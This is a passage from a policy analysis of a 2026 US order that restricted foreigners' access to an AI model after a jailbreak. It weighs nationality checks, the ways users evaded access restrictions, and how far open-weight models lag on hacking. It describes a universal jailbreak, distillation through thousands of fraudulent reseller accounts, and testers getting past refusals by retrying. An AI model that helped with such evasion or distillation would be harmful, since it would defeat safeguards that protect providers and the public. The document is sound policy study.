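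It is unclear how much the order disrupted work inside Anthropic. McGuire presumed that foreign employees had lost access to the model they worked on, but didn't know. Anthropic finished the new classifier while the order was in force, so the order didn't prevent the repair, though it may have slowed it. Rozenshtein is more concerned about the longer term, and argues that such controls would make it very difficult for American AI companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on. That seems right for a permanent rule. The eighteen-day order probably did little harm by itself, but it gave foreign researchers with offers from both San Francisco and London a reason to prefer London.

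The partial reopening on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but, as Mayer Brown notes, not for Fable 5. On paper, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could work with the version that had fewer safeguards for the next four days, but still needed a licence to work with the one whose safeguards the company was repairing. Officials and the company may have had an understanding about this that never became public.

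Published accounts don't explain why the letter exempted whole organisations and their foreign staff. One reason may be that licensing each foreign employee, as with the engineer in Ohio, would have been slow. The approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, and their security teams are likely to include foreign nationals. If Lutnick had exempted only Americans, each organisation would have had to apply for licences for its other staff and keep them from seeing the model's answers until the licences were approved. At the 2025 average of 62 days, the approvals would have arrived in late August. Officials could check a short list of companies much faster, and the companies had already vetted their own employees.

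The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which the Commerce Department had set up to review the policy, reported in 2007. According to GAO, the committee accepted that the controls could keep hostile governments from using civilian technology for military purposes, but found that they imposed costs that foreign competitors didn't face. It also proposed a faster process for "trusted entities", organisations that had shown they could protect the technology themselves.

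### From employees to customers

A company that buys access to a model for its staff is in much the same position as the laboratory in Ohio. It knows its employees, can restrict their accounts, and could lose its contract if one of them misuses the model. A provider could reasonably ask the company to certify who will have access, as employers already do when they sponsor a visa, though the provider would still be relying on the company's word, as BIS does.

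Case-by-case review could not handle individual customers. If Fable 5 had a million foreign users, a hypothetical number, and each needed an application, BIS would take 33 years to process them at its 2025 pace. Listing many people on one application would reduce the paperwork, but officials would still have to review information about each person or approve the list without doing so.

AI providers also have less incentive to turn people away than the employer in Ohio, which is protecting its own designs. A provider that answers a stranger's question gives away none of its own secrets, and it loses a subscription each time it refuses a customer. It has some reason to care, because misuse can damage its reputation and bring another letter from the Commerce Secretary. But the officials who defended the exemption for chip technology were relying on companies' fear of losing their most valuable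 property, which a chat with a customer seldom puts at risk.

A provider could still copy the simplest part of the procedure and ask every customer for a passport. It would then know about as much as the laboratory knew about its engineer before reviewing her résumé, her publications and the work she wanted to do. When an employee has an Indian passport, the employer begins a review that nearly always ends in approval. A provider applying a nationality rule would refuse a customer with the same passport without further review, and would give access to an American who had a jailbreak.

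## Checking users' nationality, and how restrictions are evaded

When someone opens an ordinary account for a hosted model, the provider can usually see an internet address, an email address or phone number, and a payment card. A business customer may also give its company registration. These details help the provider work out where customers are and sometimes who owns a business. A nationality rule depends on citizenship and immigration status, which are much harder to observe.

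### What each signal shows

Suppose a Brazilian accountant moves to Chicago on a work visa and signs up for Fable 5. She is a foreign person, but she has an American internet address, a card from a Chicago bank and an Illinois driver's licence, which isn't reserved for citizens. An American colleague who has moved to Lisbon isn't a foreign person, but has a Portuguese internet address, phone number and card. A provider that inferred nationality from these details would get both wrong. The June order would have barred the colleague too, because it covered every foreign destination, so Anthropic would have needed to establish both location and nationality.

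| What the provider sees | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection comes from | The user's real location, if they use a virtual private network (VPN) to route traffic through another country |
| Phone number | The country of the phone company | Where the user lives |
| Payment card | The country of the bank | Who uses the account |
| Company registration | Where the company is organised | Who ultimately owns it, and who its users are |
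| Driver's licence | Identity and usually residence | Citizenship, in most cases |
| Passport | Identity and one citizenship | Other citizenships, US permanent residency, refugee status |

Providers' existing rules rely mostly on location. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* warns that the company may block accounts used outside the listed countries. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

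Officials have also preferred to identify remote users of American technology by location and ownership. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants case-by-case review of certain chip exports to China has to list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. The rule doesn't require the company to report anyone's citizenship.

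### Documents, companies and resellers

An American passport proves the holder's US nationality, but many Americans don't have one. A birth certificate can show that someone was born in the United States, but it has no photograph linking it to the person who presents it.

A foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder is a foreign person under the EAR, because the holder may also be an American citizen or have a green card. An employment authorization card, which lets a non-citizen work in the United States, may belong to a refugee, who isn't a foreign person, or to a visa holder's spouse, who usually is. A provider would have to accept combinations of documents and train people to judge them. It would also have to repeat the checks, since people's immigration status can change.

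A provider can't see most of the people who use its models through a business account, because the requests come from the company's software. It may know only the company and the employee who signed the contract. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, built its product on Anthropic's models, so lawyers could use the product without an Anthropic account.

Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Other resellers, called aggregators, offer many companies' models through a single account, and some automatically obscure information about the user. Anthropic could require every reseller to check nationality, but it would then rely on companies that earn money from each additional customer to check carefully.

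### Identity checks in 2026

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for "a few use cases". An outside firm, Persona, asks the customer for a physical government identity document, such as a passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and sometimes for a live selfie. A business also provides its legal name, address and registration number.

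OpenAI's checks are similar. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a document must show the person's full name, date of birth and photograph. It doesn't have to show citizenship, and the company accepts residence permits and employment authorization cards. Each individual can verify only one account or organisation.

Both companies check customers' identities, which helps them enforce bans and catch repeat offenders. Neither page describes a nationality check. The companies could probably add one fairly quickly for people who submit passports, but it would take much longer for everyone else.

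Customers don't always know what a document check is meant to establish. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder wherever they lived. In another post, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer described submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and didn't let the developer try again with a passport. One complaint doesn't show how common such failures are, but a rule that depended on foreign documents would presumably produce more of them.

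Neither company appears to publish an error rate for these checks. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives only overall figures for bans. Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals come to less than 0.4% of the bans, but this doesn't measure the accuracy of identity checks, because it covers bans for every reason and many people banned by mistake may not have appealed.

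Government tests of similar systems give a better idea of what to expect. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems on genuine and fraudulent identity documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one system met the target for catching false documents, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine ones. Incode's system, a strong performer, wrongly rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of false ones, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

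Matching a selfie to the document can also go wrong. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems in the same series of tests met the minimum standards, and only five met the stricter goals. In a separate study for the General Services Administration, a federal agency, researchers tried five complete identity checks on nearly 4,000 volunteers. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reports that the worst check wrongly refused 53.1% of the volunteers. Two of the five worked about equally well for all demographic groups, and two others performed poorly for at least one.

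An earlier Homeland Security test of 12 document-checking systems found that accuracy depended on which state had issued the document and which phone the person used. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the department recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and a federal standard for digital identity now includes this advice. These tests checked whether a document was genuine or belonged to the person presenting it. A system could do both perfectly without establishing whether someone with an Illinois licence was an American.

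### What a 1% error rate means

If a check wrongly refuses 1% of a million people entitled to use a model, 10,000 lose access. At Incode's 0.6% rate, 6,000 would lose access, and at the 10% limit in the federal advice, 100,000 would.

Suppose that 1,000 foreign persons also try to gain access using forged American documents, and that the system accepts 13.79% of forgeries, as Incode's did. About 138 get in, and the system refuses the other 862. With a 1% error rate for honest users, it refuses 10,862 people in total, 92% of whom had a right to use the model. The provider can't tell from a refusal alone whether the person had that right.

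Letting people try again would help, since Anthropic says a better photo or a different document resolves most failures. If second attempts rescued a hypothetical 70% of the 10,000, 3,000 would remain. But forgers would get a second attempt too. Strict limits on retries make forgery harder, but they also leave more people in the position of the developer with the Taiwanese card.

These figures also depend on everyone having a suitable document. If 30% of the million (another invented figure) had no proof of their citizenship or immigration status, the provider would have to turn away 300,000 people even if the software made no mistakes. It could accept driver's licences instead, but then it would admit the accountant in Chicago and many other foreign persons.

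### Italy and China in 2023

The best measurements of evasion come from ChatGPT's first year, when access rules relied on location and few people had to show identity documents. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France by whether each published a new software release on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

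On the first two working days after the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer became about 50% less likely to publish a release, relative to those in the other countries. The difference was not significant over the next three working days. Meanwhile, Italians searched for VPNs much more often. On Google's 100-point scale, searches were 52 points higher on the first working day than the researchers predicted from other EU countries, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. The number of people using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by roughly 9%.

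Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that people quickly got round Italy's ChatGPT ban. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't observe anyone using ChatGPT, and some programmers may have worked without it. The fall in releases is also less dramatic than it sounds, because releases are rare, programmers without a listed employer showed no effect, and broader measures of coding activity didn't change significantly.

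In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for ChatGPT's style in scientific papers. At the time, OpenAI excluded users in China, Russia and several other countries by requiring an internet address and phone number from a permitted country. The researchers asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of abstracts written before its launch, then trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the polished versions, which overused words such as "delve". They ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal publishes them.

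By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was available. The first major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public only at the end of that month. In biology and medicine, estimated use over the whole period was 7.9 percentage points higher in countries without legal access, after adjusting for the month and type of research. In the second collection, which was mostly computing, physics and mathematics, it was 2.2 points higher.

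A restriction could reduce use in China and still leave it higher than elsewhere, because Chinese scientists have a particularly strong reason to want help with English. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher where OpenAI didn't offer the service. This makes a large effect from the restriction less likely, but South Korean scientists are an imperfect guide to what Chinese scientists would have done with unrestricted access. The researchers found no significant difference in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, but this is weak evidence because the classifier was then flagging few more papers than it had wrongly flagged before ChatGPT existed.

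So the study can't show how much use the restriction prevented, but it is good evidence that many people got past it. OpenAI acted against more traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024, but RTÉ reported in September 2025 that some people in China were still using VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Claude.

Most people in these studies were presumably trying to do ordinary work. Criminals may be more determined, but also more worried about being identified.

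### Ownership rules and fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that firms from countries such as China also got around location rules by continuing to use Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore served this purpose. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred companies, wherever they operated, that were more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region.

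A rule about ownership is more practical than one about citizenship, because a company has one ownership structure but may have thousands of employees. It also lets a Chinese engineer at a French bank keep using Claude. But it works only if Anthropic knows which company is behind an account.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, trying to copy its abilities through distillation. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

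The laboratories bought access from resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of these exchanges came before the ownership rule and how many came after, so we can't tell whether the rule reduced the traffic. Other companies had similar problems. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Lawfare mentions a campaign of 100,000 queries against Google's Gemini.

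The US government's fullest account of how restrictions are evaded is a joint advisory on Chinese distillation, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. They described a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams of developers, and software that automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

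The advisory dates Alibaba's campaign to late 2025 and StepFun's to late 2025 and early 2026. Both included Claude models, so the ownership rule evidently didn't end the practice. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They don't say when Moonshot collected the data, but it must have been either in the three days before the June shutdown or after Fable 5 came back in July. By then Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies for at least nine months.

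An identity check for every account would make such networks harder to run. If each person could verify only one account, a network of 20,000 accounts would need documents from 20,000 people. If the network used forgeries instead, and the provider's software accepted 13.79% of them, it would have to submit about 145,000 forgeries. The provider would have many chances to notice that something was wrong. But someone who wants to use a jailbreak needs only one account and might find one person willing to lend their identity.

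### How much delay and exposure evasion causes

A restriction can be useful even when people evade it, because evasion takes time and leaves evidence. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and it traced some of the accounts to individual researchers. It identified Moonshot partly because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training.

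In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting the copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory recommended three measures that can work without knowing users' nationality: monitoring for unusual behaviour, sharing information between companies, and subtly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers.

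Most of these traces come from the volume of requests, and someone using a jailbreak to find one software flaw doesn't need to send many. An identity check would give the provider or its contractor a document and perhaps a photograph of whoever opened the account, even if that person sent few requests. That might deter Americans from lending their identities and help the police find those who did. But the provider would have the same records if it checked everyone's identity and still let foreigners in.

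The delay is easy to overestimate. Italian programmers seem to have needed about two working days to recover, which would help if the developer could repair a jailbreak within a week. People with an established network need less time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Evasion doesn't necessarily cost more. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies cut the cost of their campaigns by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A lone attacker couldn't save money that way, and might avoid resellers for fear that they would read the prompts or pass them on.

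None of this evidence measures the share of people whom a restriction stops, which the formula for a rule's benefit requires. Providers count the accounts they catch, and the studies of Italy and China estimated how ordinary people responded. Someone who wanted to misuse a model but gave up at an identity check would probably not appear in any of these figures.

### Access through someone else's account

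An attacker who takes over another organisation's access may never have to open an account. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's threat report got in this way, using stolen API keys. Even a model limited to a few trusted partners, such as Mythos 5, has this weakness, because checking who may join does little if an outsider can use a partner's access.

If attackers in Pyongyang hijacked an AI tool that an American bank runs on a hosted model, the model's provider would receive their requests through the bank's account, along with requests from the bank's employees. A nationality check on new accounts wouldn't identify the attackers, because they never opened an account.

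The bank might notice them sooner than the provider would, because it knows what its staff normally use the tool for. But it would have to be monitoring its own systems, and rules about who may open an account don't require it to do that.

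## Whether the same help is available from other models

Blocking someone's access to Fable 5 doesn't prevent misuse if they can get the same help from another model. If the other models available to them are less capable, the block makes a difference only for tasks that Fable 5 can do and those models can't.

The factor *s* in the formula for a rule's benefit is the share of the remaining harm that people could do with help from elsewhere. It was probably close to 1 for the jailbreak in Amazon's report, but it might have been much lower, at least for a few months, for a jailbreak that unlocked everything Fable 5 could do.

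### Anthropic's comparison

During the shutdown, Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It says that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce that exploit. Anthropic lists eight: Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and five Claude models (Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5). Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line of models, so the exploit can't have been very hard.

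Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on the list because a Chinese company makes it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have added Opus 4.8 to his letter to Anthropic and sent OpenAI the same kind of letter, but he had no comparable way to stop someone in Moscow from using Kimi.

Anthropic wanted this result, and its account leaves out the prompts, the number of attempts and the success rates. Some models may have needed many more attempts than others to find a flaw. Still, the claim is modest, and independent tests from the same summer show models well below Fable 5's level doing harder tasks than finding simple flaws and writing a script to exploit one.

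### If the jailbreak had exposed more

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 might have given ordinary customers much of that ability. Most of the published tests cover Mythos Preview, the April version, so they may understate the risk in June.

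The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated a Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June, four days after the order. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and compared it with leading American models on two hacking tests.

In the first test, ExploitBench, a model receives a flawed copy of the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and the patch that fixes the flaw. It has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and scores range from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The model therefore starts roughly where the output in Amazon's report stopped, with a patch and most of the attack still to write. The second test is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

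| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |

An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. That seems true for building exploits, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the puzzles.

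British tests show a similar split. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the short expert-level tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview was stronger at long attacks. AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to break, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. That version of Mythos Preview also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

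Open-weight models were much further behind on the most dangerous work. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the leading models at both exploits and network attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The American models reached full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

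These results give a rough idea of *s* for a serious jailbreak. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 71% as much as Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.2 scored 37% as much. If harm were proportional to score, *s* would be about 0.7 for someone who could use GPT-5.5 and 0.4 for someone limited to GLM-5.2. But the worst attacks need the last step, which Kimi K3 failed every time. For those attacks, an *s* of 0.1 seems a defensible guess for people who have only open-weight models.

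The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. An attacker who moved from Fable 5 to the public version of GPT-5.5 might therefore have needed a second jailbreak. The attacker would have had little trouble getting help from GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without a malicious framing.

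The order left GPT-5.5 available to foreigners. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the order therefore did little for national security. This argument is persuasive for the jailbreak Amazon found, but it goes too far for a jailbreak that gave users access to Mythos-level exploit writing, because GPT-5.5 was at best a partial substitute and had its own safeguards. Even a government worried about the second kind of jailbreak would have done better to write a rule covering every American developer with a comparable model.

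### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups estimate the lag by taking an open-weight model and asking when a closed model first did as well.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on simulated network attacks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, found that the newer GLM-5.3 was about where the best closed models had been six to seven months before. The two groups use different tests, so their results don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

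The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The shorter figure is a poor guide to the gap in hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities before publishing the weights. If other Chinese companies do the same, the gap in hacking could widen while the gap in everything else closes. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model, and it is hard to know how much of the lost ability a skilled group could restore.

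### An expiry date for access controls

An access control can keep an ability from people who can run open-weight models only until one of those models has the same ability. If open-weight models lag hosted ones by *L* months, and the ability first appeared in a hosted model *a* months ago, a control that starts now can keep it from them for at most about *L* − *a* months.

Suppose Fable 5 and Mythos 5 introduced a dangerous ability on 9 June 2026, and a jailbreak exposed it. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which is AISI's figure, they would catch up between 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027. An order on 12 June could limit access to the ability for nearly the whole lag. If the jailbreak came to light on 9 September, an order could limit access for only one to four months. By February 2027, an order would come too late to keep the ability from anyone.

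These dates are less certain than they appear. Mythos Preview already had some of Mythos 5's capabilities in April, so open-weight models might match those capabilities two months sooner. Catching up could also take longer, since AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Later events fit the estimate fairly well. Barry's figure implies that by late October the best open-weight model had roughly reached the closed frontier of late March to late April. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the model scored higher than Fable 5 on the general index Raschka uses. So 148 days after Fable 5's launch, anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model with a better overall score, though probably not one as good at hacking.

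The expiry date hardly mattered for the June order, because the order lasted 18 days, but it matters much more for a standing rule. A standing rule that always covered the newest models wouldn't expire as a whole, since each new model would bring new abilities to protect. It would keep the people it stopped several months behind, but it couldn't keep any one ability from them permanently.

How soon a substitute becomes available also depends on who the adversary is. A criminal gang has to wait for someone to publish a model's weights, but a Chinese intelligence service may be able to use a Chinese laboratory's unreleased models, which could be ahead of anything the public can download. So the intelligence service may get a substitute soonest, even though the case for a nationality rule is otherwise strongest for users like it.

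### Whether a lead buys time for better safeguards

A few months could still be valuable. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, made the general argument to Schneider four days after the order. He said that powerful AI is difficult to regulate and that the United States needs a large lead over China because "you're going to need time to figure this stuff out". If the two countries are level, he argued, officials will either write bad rules in a hurry or slow their own companies down and lose the lead.

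McGuire also thought that jailbreaking had become harder over the previous year or two, and that AI would help make it harder still. If so, a lead gives developers time to improve their safeguards before equally capable models are widely available. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get comparable models without the safeguards.

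Restricting access might even increase the lead, *L*, which would delay the expiry of every other control. American laboratories use their own models to speed up their research, and McGuire said that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up theirs. Chinese laboratories also benefit from distilling American models.

This is a good argument for the targeted restriction on Chinese laboratories that McGuire wanted, but a much weaker one for a ban on all foreign persons. McGuire called it "insane" that Canadians could not use the American models while loopholes let the chips used to make them go to China. A programmer in Toronto doesn't shorten the American lead by using Fable 5. A ban on foreigners also wastes part of the preparation time, because it stops defenders in other countries from using the model to prepare.

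One reply to McGuire is that careful regulation may not require a big lead. Lawfare points out that China has required a security assessment for every public-facing AI service, and that more than 700 generative models had completed the filing by the end of 2025 without any obvious damage to a fast-moving industry. This shows that review before release need not seriously harm the industry, but it is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, since much of the Chinese system exists to control content.

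Another reply is that denying access hasn't worked very well so far. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have kept releasing more capable open models despite American export restrictions. On AISI's measure, the lag in hacking ability shrank while chip controls were in force. The lag might have shrunk faster without the controls, so this doesn't prove they failed, but it is a reason not to count on the lead lasting.

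### When a ban moves misuse somewhere worse

The calculation so far assumes that people who switch models do the same harm as before. They could do more if they switch to an open-weight model, because its developer can't watch for abuse or ban users the way the provider of a hosted model can.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign users attempt 100 units of harm with a hosted model and the provider's monitoring stops 30, so 70 happen. The government then bans foreign users, and nobody evades the ban. If people responsible for 40 units switch to an equally good unmonitored model and the rest give up, the harm falls to 40. If people responsible for 80 units switch, it rises to 80. The ban increases harm whenever the share of attempted harm that moves to the unmonitored model is larger than the share the provider would have failed to stop.

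Nearly any model can provide the help that minor jailbreaks unlock, so a ban aimed at them could easily not be worthwhile. A ban is more likely to help with the most dangerous abilities, because few people could successfully move that work to another model. The better the provider's monitoring, the more a ban has to achieve to be worthwhile.

Misusers switch models when safeguards hinder them, as Zhipu and the platform that served the chikungunya researchers did. Neither case involved a nationality rule, and the models Zhipu switched to were still hosted, so someone could monitor their use.

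Price would deter few people. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model was considerably weaker on that test. It occasionally refused one of the shorter tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

### What a government can still control

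A nationality rule cannot block access to a model once its weights are public, because people can use the model without an account. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work in this situation, but only at the right chokepoints.

Chip controls are much better suited to slowing the training of new models than to stopping misuse of existing ones. Running a model does require chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers with Nvidia's data-centre chips, which few people have at home. But even a very large model probably needs no more than a few dozen chips to run, far below the threshold of about 760 H100s in BIS's November rule, and an attacker can rent them by the hour.

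The United States could also act before publication, while the weights are still on an American developer's servers. That would cover Amazon Ergo but none of the Chinese models that have led the field. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* says some officials have suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. It opposes a ban but wants developers of open models to be required to reduce the risks too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the administration's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. An American ban on Chinese weights could keep them off American servers, but a hacker in Russia could still download them from a server elsewhere.

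The Chinese government has more influence than the US government over how long export controls stay useful. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. If it told Chinese companies to keep their best hacking models private, criminals everywhere would have to wait longer for a substitute, but China's own intelligence services might still get access immediately.

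## What export controls on encryption and hacking tools achieved and cost

When substitutes are on the way, a government that restricts access to software can at best delay people from getting the same capabilities. The United States tried to do this with encryption in the 1990s, and later joined other governments in controlling hacking tools. Both efforts lasted for years, so there is more evidence about their effects than about those of the June order, which lasted 18 days.

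### How the encryption controls worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number stored as a row of bits (zeros and ones). Anyone without it can try every possible key until one works, and each extra bit doubles how many keys there are to try.

The State Department controlled encryption products as munitions, under the same regulations as weapons. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes foreign messages harder for intelligence agencies to read. They were also meant to give officials a detailed look at new products, and some influence over them, because companies had to apply before exporting.

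Companies could avoid the munitions rules by weakening the encryption in their products. From 1992, mass-market software with 40-bit keys qualified for the Commerce Department's lighter rules. The study's committee found no specific analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

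| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72,000 trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

A billion such computers working together on a 128-bit key would still need nearly a million times the age of the universe. The 40-bit limit therefore kept the encryption in exported products weak enough for the National Security Agency to break, but a student could break it too.

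American companies could legally sell encryption of any strength at home, but about half of their sales were abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of each product was expensive. Netscape, which made a leading web browser, sold a 128-bit version in boxes but offered only a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could get the downloads too. Most Americans chose the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many wouldn't bother.

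The export rules made exceptions for banks, for companies under American control, and for products that only checked a user's identity. These exceptions could produce odd results. The committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational's customer-support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the rules had made that difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

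### Whether the controls delayed strong encryption

Officials made a serious case for the controls. In one of the lawsuits described below, a State Department official told the court that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep vital secrets from American agencies. The official said that terrorists and drug smugglers, for example, could use encryption to hide their messages. Supporters also pointed out that a significant share of the foreign traffic that intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted.

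The National Research Council agreed that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. They had clearly limited sales abroad by American companies, which accounted for over half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies offered ordinary software with encryption built in. Foreigners could download separate encryption programs from the internet, but people used these less because they were less convenient, and an intelligence agency benefits if most of its targets don't use encryption.

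Even opponents thought the controls had an effect. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption. Campaigners had a reason to exaggerate the harm, but their agreement with the officials is still notable.

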